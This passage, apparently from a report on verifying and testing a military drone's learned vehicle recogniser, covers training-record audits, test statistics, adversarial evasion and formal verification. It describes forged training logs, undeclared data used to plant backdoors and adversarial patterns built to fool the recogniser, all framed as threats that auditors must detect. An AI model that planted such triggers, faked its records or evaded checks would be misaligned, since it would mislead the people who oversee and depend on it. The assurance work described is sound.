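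The theory did not hold up. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) showed in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that forgers could exploit the tolerance for noise and the predictable choice of steps to check, with less work than honest training takes. They concluded that nobody can make proof-of-learning provably secure without a better understanding of how training behaves. Several of them had worked on the original proposal, which counts in their favour.

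Choosing the stretches at random removes the predictability. If a company has faked a share s of its run and the auditor repeats k random stretches, Nguyen and colleagues calculate that she hits at least one fully faked stretch with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

An auditor who checks 29 randomly chosen stretches of a training run has about a 95 per cent chance of catching a company that faked a tenth of the run, but only a 25 per cent chance if it faked a hundredth. She must choose the stretches after the company has handed over the hashes of its checkpoints, because otherwise it could prepare the ones she would check.

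Nguyen and colleagues tested their system on 2,700 runs of three kinds of network, and it wrongly rejected up to 4.4 per cent of honest runs. They also found that forgeries built from genuine training statistics looked no more unusual than honest records, so an auditor shouldn't trust a log just because it looks plausible. Their networks had at most 500,000 weights, and a drone's network may have hundreds of times more.

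Proof of training data addresses a different question, namely whether the company used the data it declared. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, noticed that language models do unusually well for a while on examples they have just seen. For an example d, they measure

M(d) = average penalty on held-back examples − penalty on d

M should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on d. A verifier can look for these jumps at every checkpoint using 1 per cent of the data, and all the new tests together add about 1.3 per cent to the computing needed for the original run. The procedure also derives the random seed from the hash of the data set, so changing a single example reshuffles all the others. This makes it very hard to find a second data set that fits the same checkpoints.

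The researchers tested this on a GPT-2 model of 124 million weights they had trained themselves, and on Pythia, a family of models from the research group EleutherAI. The Pythia test is a rare case of outsiders checking a developer's training history, although EleutherAI had published its checkpoints and data order and had no reason to deceive anyone. In simulated frauds on GPT-2, the method detected invented checkpoints, two runs spliced together, and data that the trainer had claimed but not used.

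The method would miss a modest amount of undeclared data in a few places, which could be enough to plant a backdoor. The verifier can't test for examples she doesn't know about, and she is unlikely to happen to rerun the part of training that used them. The method doesn't cover reinforcement learning, and it may need changes for image models, which are trained on the same pictures many times. It therefore suits the drone poorly, since the drone's recogniser is an image model and its buyers have most to fear from a hidden trigger.

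*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) has since made undeclared data much harder to hide. Its software runs beside the training program, adds a signed entry to a hash chain for every change to the weights, and repeats a random 1 per cent of those changes. On language models of 100 million to 2 billion weights, it almost always detected added, removed or swapped data in the amounts that known poisoning attacks require. Training the largest model took at most 19 per cent longer. The practical version assumes that the trainer can't alter or imitate the checking software, even though it runs on the trainer's computers. A ministry could make that assumption safer by supplying the computers.

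With a zero-knowledge proof, the company could convince an auditor that a statement about its secret data or weights is true without revealing either. Proving every training step is still very slow. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that took about 15 minutes per step on an image network, so a run of 78,000 steps would take more than two years. The paper's own method proves only the model's test results. The company commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses the test inputs, and the company proves how the model scored on them. For a model of 13 billion weights, proving the main operations took 131 seconds. This method doesn't verify the training history. An army can follow the same order of events without advanced cryptography by asking for the model's hash before it shows anyone the test pictures.

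An army could demand hash chains, outside timestamps and random repetition in a contract today. The newer proofs are promising, but researchers have so far tested them mostly on language models, so it would be premature to approve a weapon because it came with such a proof.

### Who may look, and who pays them

An auditor can't repeat any training without access to the data. Combat footage may be classified, and then she needs a security clearance and a room approved for classified material. The company may also regard its training method as a trade secret, and cryptography may not keep it secret. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that zero-knowledge proofs of training hide the data and the model but not the training process.

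The army may also have no right to the material under its contract. Lugo and Davis list 20 documents that American officials may need when they buy software, including a 2019 instruction on intellectual property and licensing. When they followed an imaginary AI programme through the planning stage, they found that guidance on governing training data and tracing models was weak or missing. An official could follow the guidance and still forget to ask for checkpoints. Officials should ask for them before signing, while several companies are competing. The contract should also allow the army to show the record to an outside auditor, who may work for another company.

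*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) defines a third party as somebody outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. An official from another branch of the same ministry would qualify, but she might hesitate to embarrass a general who influences her next posting. The inspector general criticised Boeing's in-house unit for much the same weakness. An auditor's independence can also depend on who pays her, who can dismiss her and who sees her report first. Independent auditors are harder to find when the work requires a security clearance, because many of the people who have one and understand machine learning probably already work for the ministry or its suppliers.

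Kim and colleagues tried their method on two working systems, a private company's tool for tagging documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They interviewed people in different roles, compared the work with a table of good practice, and then asked six experts to assess the method. The method revealed problems particular to each system. Interviews help an auditor because an engineer may mention a version tried in July that is missing from the log. But the researchers were testing their own method on civilian systems, and the trial did not measure how often an auditor would catch a falsified record. An army could measure this by planting false entries in a practice record and hiring auditors to look for them.

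### A record worth stealing

A detailed record is also a good target for spies. An enemy who obtained it would learn which vehicles the drone misses, at what distance, and which nets confuse it. The record puts in one place information that might otherwise be spread across a dozen laptops, and every auditor with a copy could lose it.

This is a serious objection to copying the record but a weaker one to keeping it, because the company needs most of the same material to retrain its model. If an army banned the record, it would lose the means to investigate faults, and the company would still hold much of the secret material.

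The army can limit the copies by disclosing only part of the record. The auditor holds the root hash, asks for particular entries and uses the hash to check that they belong to the original record. If an entry is short, an enemy who has its hash can guess the text, such as "fails in snow", hash the guess and see whether the two hashes match. Adding a long secret random number to each entry before hashing it prevents this.

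Repeating random stretches exposes more data than one might expect. Jia and colleagues give a formula for the share of pictures that a verifier will see if she repeats a fraction f of the steps in each of E passes through the data:

1 − (1 − f)ᴱ

An auditor who checks 3 per cent of the steps in each of 200 training passes sees 99.8 per cent of the pictures, because every pass shuffles them again. If she checks the same share of steps in only ten passes, she sees about 26 per cent of the pictures, but the company could then cheat in the other 190 passes unless she chooses the ten after it has committed to its checkpoints.

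A better solution, which Choi and colleagues suggest, is to give the verifier only hashes and run the checks on a secure cluster that both sides trust and that is cut off from other networks. This should be easier for armies than for a civil regulator because armies already have secure buildings. Processors that isolate a computation and certify what they ran are a cheaper alternative, but *OVIG* (2026) calls them an incomplete safeguard because attackers may still access the data through the hardware or the host computer.

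The most sensitive material can go into a sealed deposit. The company encrypts the full record and leaves it with a government archive, and the auditor keeps a hash of the record. The ministry and the company each hold part of the key, and they open the deposit together after an accident or a dispute. If the company might refuse to cooperate, a third key-holder can be added so that the ministry can open the deposit without the company.

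A corrupted file can still have a valid hash, so people may not discover that a deposit is unusable until they need it. The auditor should therefore open a randomly chosen part of the deposit on the day the company delivers it and try to repeat some of the training from it. Even a good deposit helps only after something has gone wrong, so someone with clearance still has to examine the labels and the known weaknesses before the drone flies.

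## What testing can show about behaviour in the field

A well-kept record can prove that version 9D of the drone's recogniser passed its tests in September. Those tests are stronger evidence that the drone will follow the right vehicle in November if the testers ran many trials and the trials closely resembled the war. The number of trials is easier to get right because testers can calculate how many they need.

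### How many clean trials it takes

Suppose the drone strikes the wrong vehicle with some unknown probability p in each attack, and that one attack has no influence on the next. The chance of n attacks in a row without a mistake is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who have just seen n clean attacks can ask how large p would have to be for that run to be a surprise. If they count anything with a chance below 5 per cent as a surprise, they solve

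(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a drone makes no mistakes in 1,000 test attacks, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent. A drone with a higher rate would make at least one mistake in more than 95 of every 100 such test campaigns.

The same rule appears in ISO 21448, a carmaking standard for hazards that can arise even when no part is broken. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) gives the distance after which test driving can stop as −ln(α)/A, where A is the highest acceptable rate of hazardous events and α is the accepted chance of passing a car that is too dangerous. With α at 0.05, this distance is about 3/A.

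The army accepts one strike on a wrong vehicle per 1,000 attacks, so it would need about 3,000 clean attacks. It can save most of them by staging only encounters with a civilian vehicle, where the corresponding limit is one switch in 50. Showing this takes 149 encounters without a switch, or more if the recogniser makes mistakes:

| Switches to a civilian vehicle | Encounters needed to show a rate below 1 in 50 |
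|---|---|
| 0 | 149 |
| 1 | 236 |
| 2 | 313 |

The testers have to choose a row before they start. If they stop whenever the count looks good, they will pass bad drones more often than 5 per cent of the time.

They also have to log what kind of mistake the drone made. Breaking off a good attack and switching to a farmer's van are both failures, but only the second can kill the farmer. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) finds that logs that record failures without their type can support dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to interpret them cautiously.

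### Why nobody can test to one in a billion

The formula requires three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years, for civil aviation's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, used a slightly different target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. A system that just met it would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, testers would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

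Repairing the software whenever it fails doesn't solve the problem. NASA researchers Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which six repairs had brought a program's failure rate below one input in 1,000. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Later repairs improve reliability less because the bugs that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives figures for a military-style command and control system. Between the system's 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

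They also calculated what a clean run is worth to an assessor who knows nothing else about the program. If it has run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so a program that has just run for 1,000 hours without failing is as likely as not to fail in the next 1,000.

Both papers are about extreme reliability targets, but an army can feasibly test for something like one failure in 1,000 attacks. Butler and Finelli accept that testers can measure even very low failure rates if a system rarely has to act and each test is quick. An attack drone partly fits this description, since its final approach takes 20 seconds and testers can replay recorded video much faster than that. Littlewood and Strigini, looking back at their argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), also deny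 that they set one numerical limit for all software. The limit depends on the system and on the other evidence available.

### What earlier evidence can add

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) shows how much testing this knowledge can replace. The assessor states a probability θ that the failure rate is no worse than some ambitious goal ε. The method then assumes the least favourable situation that fits this belief: the rate is exactly ε with probability θ, and otherwise it is just above the limit p. After n clean trials, the assessor's confidence that the system meets the limit is

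θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

By the ordinary calculation, a self-driving car must drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it has no more fatal accidents than human drivers. An assessor who is already 90 per cent confident that the car is 100 times safer than people needs only 69 million miles, while one who is 10 per cent confident needs 476 million. If the drone's developers aimed for one wrong vehicle in 10,000 attacks, the same formula gives about 830 attacks without a wrong vehicle for the confident assessor and 5,700 for the doubtful one, compared with 3,000 by the ordinary calculation.

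This is a good reply to the claim that testing always takes too long, as long as the assessor can justify the 90 per cent. According to the paper, a fairly simple, conventionally built safety system that engineers have verified might justify it for a car. It is hard to see what would justify it for a tank recogniser. The army would need to know how many similar networks, trained on similar data, met their goals in combat, and few armies have such records. Littlewood and Strigini write that an assessor who wants a typical time to failure of a million hours, but will test for only 1,000, essentially has to believe in the million hours before testing starts.

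The count of trials also restarts when a model is retrained, because 3,000 clean attacks with version 9D do not count as trials of version 10. The Department of Defense lists the rapid pace of changes as one reason testers find it hard to generalise from particular results. If a company retrains its model every week, each version needs either a new set of trials or an argument that it is no worse than the last one.

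### Trials that repeat each other

All these formulas treat each trial as a fresh draw. Suppose the team stages 150 encounters, 15 on each of ten days, with the same van and the same weather all day. The encounters on any one day will tend to succeed or fail together. Statisticians make a rough correction for this:

effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of trials in each group and ρ is the correlation between trials in the same group. If ρ is 0.2, the 150 encounters provide only as much information as about 39 independent ones. A test with no failures then shows a failure rate below about 7 per cent instead of 2.

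In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) worked through the case of a nuclear plant's protection system and concluded that assuming independence can make an assessment "extremely optimistic". In a companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), they found that a perfect run sometimes deserves less confidence than a run with a few failures, because a perfect run can be a sign that the trials were all much the same. The drone's testers can reduce this problem cheaply by borrowing 30 different vans and spreading the encounters over more days.

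### When the field draws the cases

Even if every trial is independent, predicting behaviour in the field from test results relies on an unstated assumption that easy and difficult cases occur as often in the tests as they will in the field.

Suppose the recogniser identifies 98 per cent of vehicles in clear air and 60 per cent in smoke. Its overall accuracy is

(share in clear air × 98) + (share in smoke × 60)

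This gives 94.2 per cent if a tenth of the vehicles are in smoke and 79 per cent if half are, even though the drone itself has not changed. The drone meets the army's requirement of 95 per cent only while smoke covers fewer than about 8 per cent of vehicles, and the enemy can raise that share by lighting more fires.

Testers should therefore report the two figures separately, so that a commander can combine them according to the day's conditions. *CUBICS* (2026) does this for safety-relevant learned components in general, estimating a failure probability for each situation. Testers also need more smoky pictures than the expected mix provides. If they take 1,000 pictures in that mix, only 100 show smoke, and the 60 per cent figure has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. With 500 smoky pictures, the margin falls to about 4 points. The army should plan using the 60 per cent figure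 where the enemy controls the smoke.

Separate figures help only with conditions that somebody thought to list, and the drone's testers had not thought of trucks under nets.

Old test results keep some value in new conditions if there is good reason to think the new conditions are no harder. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a self-driving car that has operated in winter and moves on to summer in the same city. If an assessor is 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 clean winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. The drone is moving from summer into snow, and its buyers can't honestly claim that snow is no harder, so they should assume that the old tests replace even fewer new ones, possibly none.

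### Four sets of data

Someone other than the developer should choose the test cases. DoD Manual 5000.101 (2024), which gives US procedures for operational tests of AI-enabled systems, divides the data into four sets.

| Data set | What it is for | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers fit the model to it | Developers; testers must also get access |
| Validation | Developers check how learning is going and tune the settings; it comes from the same population as the training data | Developers; testers must also get access |
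| Test | Developers and testers measure the finished model in the same way | Both |
| Independent test | Testers assess how the model would perform in operation | Testers only |

The independent set must share no examples with the other sets. It must represent operations and include both familiar and unfamiliar cases, and it may contain synthetic images. Each programme appoints a trusted agent to help the testers build and maintain the set.

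Hiding the test set from developers guards against honest mistakes as well as cheating. Suppose a developer sees that the set contains a dozen tanks in orchards. She adds orchard pictures to the training data and the score rises, but the drone is no better at finding tanks in villages. Developers can also learn about the set from repeated scores, so testers can report just a pass or fail and replace pictures after using them.

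If the test set is kept secret, developers can't repair faults that nobody shows them. A sensible compromise is to give them the pictures the system got wrong after each round and collect new ones for the next. A hidden set can also be unrepresentative, so the manual suggests that testers measure how much their data differ from the training set and how closely they match the real operating environment. The second measurement requires recent pictures from the front.

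### Recognition in unfamiliar surroundings

Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured the gap between test and field performance. He trained a network to distinguish 40 models of civilian vehicle in images from synthetic aperture radar, which builds pictures from radar echoes and works at night and through cloud. The network was right on 96.8 per cent of unseen images from the training locations, but on only 22.8 per cent of images from three new locations. Guessing would be right 2.5 per cent of the time.

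A small part of the drop came from the background. In a version of the test that split the pictures at random, Shaya blanked out the vehicles and trained a network on what was left. The network still named the missing vehicle correctly 63.3 per cent of the time. At the new locations the background was misleading, and a network trained with most of it blanked out did better but reached only 30.8 per cent accuracy. That recovers 8 of the 74 percentage points lost, so an army can't expect to close the gap just by cropping its pictures. A larger model already trained on about 180,000 radar images relied on the background even more.

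Accuracy also fell as the viewing angle moved away from those in training. With the amount of training data held constant, it averaged 57 per cent when the radar looked down at an angle 15 degrees from the nearest one in training, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45. Adding training pictures from the new angle for only some vehicle types can make the network worse at recognising the others. At a 45-degree gap, it recognised the types without such pictures only 9.0 per cent of the time when most types had them, compared with 22.4 per cent when no type did. An army that adds new pictures of tanks but not of vans could therefore make the drone worse at recognising vans.

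These were research networks tested on public data, and the data set's makers designed the change of location to be hard, so a fielded system might lose much less accuracy. The check with blanked-out vehicles takes little effort, and any programme office could demand it. If a copy of the recogniser trained on images with the vehicles blanked out scores well, the background contains clues to the answers and the ordinary test score may be inflated.

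*Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller experiment with real footage from Ukraine. A general-purpose model classified 289 images of military vehicles cut from three public videos. It was correct for 81 per cent of the images in one video, 88 per cent in another and 45 per cent in the third, depending on the quality of the footage. Because the model had no further training for this task, the spread matters more than the absolute figures. A tester who used only the two easier videos would have expected better than 80 per cent everywhere, and even all three videos cover only three sets of conditions.

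Alblas and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO also tried to automate the search for the causes of errors. One model groups the test pictures by their surroundings and another briefly describes each group, so that testers can see where mistakes are most common. The method picked out disturbances the researchers had added to photographs of dogs, but with military vehicles the descriptions of different groups overlapped, so a person still has to go through the failures.

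The choice of pictures and categories limits what a test can show. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) sets up a camouflage test with 190 pictures of uncovered military vehicles and 303 of the same types under branches, nets or special covers that also hide them from other sensors. Comparing results on the two sets lets testers isolate much of the effect of the camouflage. However, most of the covered vehicles were photographed from close by at ground level, so the test measures how well a system identifies a vehicle rather than how well it finds one from the air. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) merges civilian and military vehicles into a single class to use civilian training data. That is reasonable for a study of detection, but even a perfect score would not show that a drone can tell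 civilian vehicles from military ones.

New conditions also affect parts of the drone other than the recogniser, and can cause failures that even a flawless recogniser would not prevent. 凤凰网's *奔向AI战争的美军，掉线了？* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report, describes a US Army exercise in the Mojave Desert in July 2026. At about 43°C, servers overheated, batteries ran flat and a drone that should have stayed in the air had to land.

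Armed forces often rate a technology's maturity on a nine-level scale, on which a prototype reaches level 7 by working in an operational environment. Browne and Bailey (2025) argue in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* that a learned component can reach this level and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. One successful demonstration in clear weather is a single trial in one condition, so it provides almost no statistical evidence of how the component will perform in the field.

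### What simulation adds

A computer can fly a million attacks in snow, smoke and darkness without losing a drone. The difficulty is that the testers want to know about the real drone, whose failure rate satisfies

P(real failure) ≤ P(simulated failure) + P(real drone fails where the simulated one succeeds)

A million simulated attacks without a failure put an upper bound of about three in a million on the simulated failure rate. To estimate how often the real drone fails where the simulation succeeds, testers have to fly a sample of the same attacks. If they fly 300 and find no disagreement with the simulation, the rate of such failures could still be as high as 1 per cent. The upper bound on the real drone's overall failure rate is therefore about 1 per cent, and another million simulated attacks would not improve it.

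Littlewood and Strigini made a similar point in 2011. Fast computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the number of tests now mattered less than doubts about the test equipment and the program that determines which answers are correct. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) offers a formal way to reason about how well simulated and real outcomes agree, but presents it as only a first step. The DoD manual requires testers to check and formally accept a simulation before they rely on it, with particular attention to how faithfully it represents the system and its surroundings. *Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Washington research institute CNAS, recommends that the Pentagon supply programmes with common, validated tools so that each one doesn't have to build its own.

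Simulation is more convincing for finding failures than for ruling them out. Testers can replay a simulated attack, moving a van one metre closer to the target each time, until the drone targets the van instead. They can then stage the same encounter on a test range. If the real drone also targets the van, they have found a fault, even if the simulation was crude.

### Deliberate attack

The enemy won't choose cases at random. If one picture in ten million fools the recogniser, random testing will almost certainly miss it, but somebody with the model's weights can search for it. Training adjusts the weights w to make the penalty L small. An attacker leaves the weights alone and looks for a small change δ to the picture x that makes the penalty for the correct label y large:

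maximise L(f_w(x + δ), y), with δ kept below a chosen size

On a battlefield, δ might be a pattern painted on a tank's roof, and the pattern has to work from many angles and in changing light. Using such a pattern to mislead a model is called evasion. The DoD manual requires testers to include evasion, along with poisoning of the training data and attempts to extract information from the model by querying it.

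If four engineers with the weights and two weeks found no pattern that worked, the army knows only that those four failed in that time. It doesn't have a failure rate. The report should therefore state what the attackers were given and how long they had. Since the enemy can recover fallen drones, at least one team should have the weights. A successful attack is much stronger evidence because it proves that the weakness exists, and it also gives the developers something to fix.

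### Testing with the people who use it

The drone's pilot chooses the target and can abort the attack until the link fails, so the pilot and the recogniser have to be tested together. Multiplying their error rates from separate tests may give a misleading figure. For example, if the recogniser marks the wrong vehicle in 2 per cent of attacks and pilots miss 10 per cent of the wrong marks, this method would predict that 0.2 per cent of attacks will go wrong.

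The multiplication fails if smoke hinders both of them. Say that a tenth of attacks take place in smoke:

| Condition | Share of attacks | Wrong marks | Wrong marks the pilot misses | Attacks that go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 90% | 1% | 5% | 0.045% |
| Smoke | 10% | 11% | 55% | 0.605% |
| All | 100% | 2% | | 0.65% |

Overall, 2 per cent of the recogniser's marks are still wrong, and the pilot's separate test score is still 90 when averaged over the same mix of conditions. But together they fail more than three times as often as multiplying their separate results would suggest.

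The DoD manual tells testers to examine whether users can predict what a system will do, including when it leaves its expected limits, and whether they notice unexpected behaviour and react to it. For the drone, this means putting wrong marks on the screen shortly before the link fails and timing the pilots' reactions. The wrong marks should be rare, because a pilot who sees one in every third test attack will watch more closely than one who has flown 200 attacks without any.

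### The Patriot losses of 2003

The Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March it hit a British Tornado, killing both crew members, and on 2 April it hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. Patriot's software followed rules that people had written, so these were not failures of a learned component. But like the recogniser, Patriot had to identify objects and help people decide whether to fire.

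The British military inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that Patriot had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The classification criteria were broad, covering many such missiles from around the world, and did not reflect the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's identification signal probably wasn't working, and the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

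In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. Coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties among as many as 60 Patriot units, which gave the units millions of opportunities to mistake a friend for an enemy. The two losses amount to about one in every 20,000 sorties. To show beforehand that the rate was lower than that, testers would have needed about 60,000 sorties without a loss, which is more than were flown in the whole air campaign.

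Testing had nevertheless given some warning. The task force noted that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had already performed poorly in many exercises. It also criticised a largely automatic way of operating that suited heavy missile attacks, although the crews in Iraq faced few missiles and many friendly aircraft. An army could make the same mistake with a vehicle recogniser if it tested the system mainly on tanks and then sent the drone to a road used mainly by vans.

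The comparison does not extend to repairs. Patriot's engineers could read the classification criteria and see why a Tornado fitted them. A learned recogniser has no such criteria to read, so after a similar mistake its engineers must work out the cause from the development record and further experiments.

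## Mathematical proof and run-time limits on a learned component

A drone that completes 3,000 test attacks without a mistake may still make one in the next. A mathematical proof can cover every input in a stated range, including inputs nobody tested. Formal verification uses such proofs to check a system against a precisely written requirement, and researchers can now do this for some neural networks. Where they can't, engineers can add simple limits outside the network and prove that the limits hold whatever the network does.

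### A proof about two units

Take a network with one input x and two units, each of which applies the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z):

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), for x from 0 to 1

Suppose y must never exceed 0.6. The method that needs the least computation tracks the lowest and highest values each part can take. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, and ReLU(x − 0.5) lies between 0 and 0.5, so y lies between 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and 1 − 0 = 1. These bounds are correct, but they don't show whether y can exceed 0.6, because the range includes values above it. The method treats the two terms as if they could vary separately. For y to reach 1, x would have to be 1 in the first term and at most 0.5 in the second.

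The exact method checks each linear case separately. A ReLU unit is either off and outputs 0, or on and outputs its input unchanged. For x up to 0.5, the second unit is off and y = x. Above 0.5, both units are on and y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. The true range is therefore 0 to 0.5, and the requirement holds for every x.

Two cases are easy to check, but every unit that could be either on or off can double the number. With 300 such units there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Another option is to split the range of x into pieces and use the quicker method on each. One piece is enough for the lower half. In the upper half, a piece of width w gives a range of 0.5 − w to 0.5 + w, so five pieces of width 0.1 complete the proof. With five inputs, splitting each range into ten would produce 100,000 pieces, and a picture has thousands of inputs.

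The leading tools enclose each unit's output between two straight lines. Here ReLU(x − 0.5) is never below x − 0.5 and never above 0.5x. Substituting these bounds shows that y is at most 0.5 and at least 0.5x, which gives the exact range without splitting into cases. In a large network the lines fit less tightly, and where the gaps matter, the tools split the problem into cases. With loose bounds, a correctly built tool may fail to prove a true requirement, but it will never prove a false one.

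### From ACAS Xu to the 2026 competition

Much of the early work used ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system whose 45 small networks advise an aircraft when to turn. Each network has 300 units, five inputs describing the aircraft's situation, and five outputs, one for each possible piece of advice. In 2017 researchers published ten properties to check. Such a property might require that a network never advise staying on course when another aircraft is close and straight ahead. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

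These checks are now routine. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools completed all 186 ACAS Xu checks, with a limit of 116 seconds per check. The tools proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample, an input that violates it, in the other 47. A counterexample shows engineers an exact situation in which the network goes wrong.

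The main part of the competition had 13 tools and 3,373 checks on 467 networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, or 94 per cent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. That figure flatters the field a little. The participants voted on which problems to include, and almost a third of the checks concerned sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 weights. The winner's results on other problems varied widely:

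| Networks | Weights in each | Property | Proved | Disproved | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Turn advice obeys the ten rules | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Wear of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | Estimated remaining life stays in range or moves the right way | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Large photo classifier | 138 million | Label stays the same when chosen pixels change slightly | 18 | 0 | 0 |
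| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Label stays the same when every colour value moves by up to 1 step in 255 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | Label stays the same under small changes | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The difficulty of checking a model depends on more than its size. The photo classifier is about 2,000 times larger than the transformers, but some of its checks changed only a single pixel, and its units are simpler to bound.

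For image networks, the usual property is robustness around one picture. If x is a picture with correct label y, the tool tries to prove that the network gives y the highest score for every x′ that satisfies

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every colour value i

A proof can rule out any harmful change to a picture up to a set size, ε, which an attack team can't do by failing to find one. But each proof covers only one picture, and ε is tiny. In one set of checks, the camera moved by about a hundredth of a millimetre. A camouflage net changes thousands of pixels by far more than any of these proofs allow.

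Developers can train a network so that its behaviour is easier to prove, but this makes it less accurate. On a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, one such network labelled 84 per cent correctly, and a tool could prove that it would still label 66 per cent correctly if every colour value moved by up to 2 steps in 255. For a similar network trained to withstand 8 steps, the figures were 57 and 35 per cent. An army that needs a network to recognise 95 out of 100 armoured vehicles would probably not accept such a loss of accuracy in exchange for proof.

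The tools also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, including the winner, which gave one. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although its makers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. An auditor would not have to trust any of these programs if each produced a proof that a small, separate program could check. Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal for the competition.

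### Why nobody can write down "is a tank"

A proof needs a requirement stated in terms of the network's inputs. ACAS Xu takes physical quantities as inputs, so "close and straight ahead" can be written as a few inequalities. The drone's recogniser takes colour values, and nobody has a formula for which pictures show a tank; such a formula could replace the network. The robustness property avoids this problem by starting from a picture that a person has already labelled. It can show that the network's answer is stable, but whether the answer is right depends on the label.

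A second network that draws pictures from a few numbers, called a generator, partly gets round this. In one competition problem, the generator draws a road scene from the distance to the vehicle ahead and four numbers that vary the surroundings. The tools then have to prove or disprove that another network can read the distance from the picture to within a margin. With only five inputs to cover, the winning tool settled 20 of 21 checks, proving 8 and disproving 12.

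The drone company could similarly prove that its recogniser finds every tank the generator can draw within some range of distances and angles. But the proof would cover only drawn tanks, so the company would still need to test whether the network responds to real tanks in the same way, as with any simulator. The generator also will not draw a type of camouflage net that was missing from its training data.

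### From the proven model to the code on the drone

Most proofs assume exact arithmetic, but the drone's computer rounds numbers. Suppose somebody has proved that the two-unit network's output y never exceeds 0.5, and the drone stores numbers in steps of 0.04. The computer can't store the 0.5 inside the second unit exactly, so it must use 0.48 or 0.52. If it uses 0.52, y can reach 0.52. The proof is still correct for the exact network, but it doesn't cover the rounded version on the drone.

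The competition has had the same problem. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke a property only within a small tolerance, so two tools could in principle give opposite answers and both score as correct. In 2026 the organisers tightened the rule and specified the software for running the networks, though borderline cases still depend on that choice of software.

Engineers can deal with rounding by leaving a margin. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, work this out for aircraft. They come from Airbus Helicopters and the French research centre ONERA. Write f for the correct answer, f₁ for the trained model and f₂ for the program on the aircraft. Then

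max |f − f₂| ≤ max |f − f₁| + max |f₁ − f₂|

If the requirement allows an error of 0.10 and the trained model's worst error is 0.07, conversion may add at most 0.03. The same reasoning applies to a classifier, which picks the answer with the highest score. If conversion moves no score by more than e, the answer can change only for pictures whose top two scores are within 2e of each other, and developers can count those pictures.

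Valot and colleagues distinguish four levels at which two versions of a model can match. At the first, they share only the mathematical formula. The second adds the number format, the third the order of every operation, and the fourth the way the hardware carries out each operation, which makes the outputs identical to the last bit. Each level reduces the difference further and takes more effort to reach, and copying a training program's arithmetic exactly would work for only one version of that program. In their industrial examples, converted models could keep the required properties even with less precise numbers.

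Their method compares the two versions on a set of test inputs, so it is better suited to transferring test results than proofs. A proof about a range of inputs carries over only if the conversion error is limited across that whole range. For the drone, it would be simpler to run the proof tool on version 9D, with its rounded weights, instead of version 9, and then check the remaining arithmetic. Agogino and colleagues also want evidence of performance from both the trained version and the executable one.

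### Limits that hold whatever the network does

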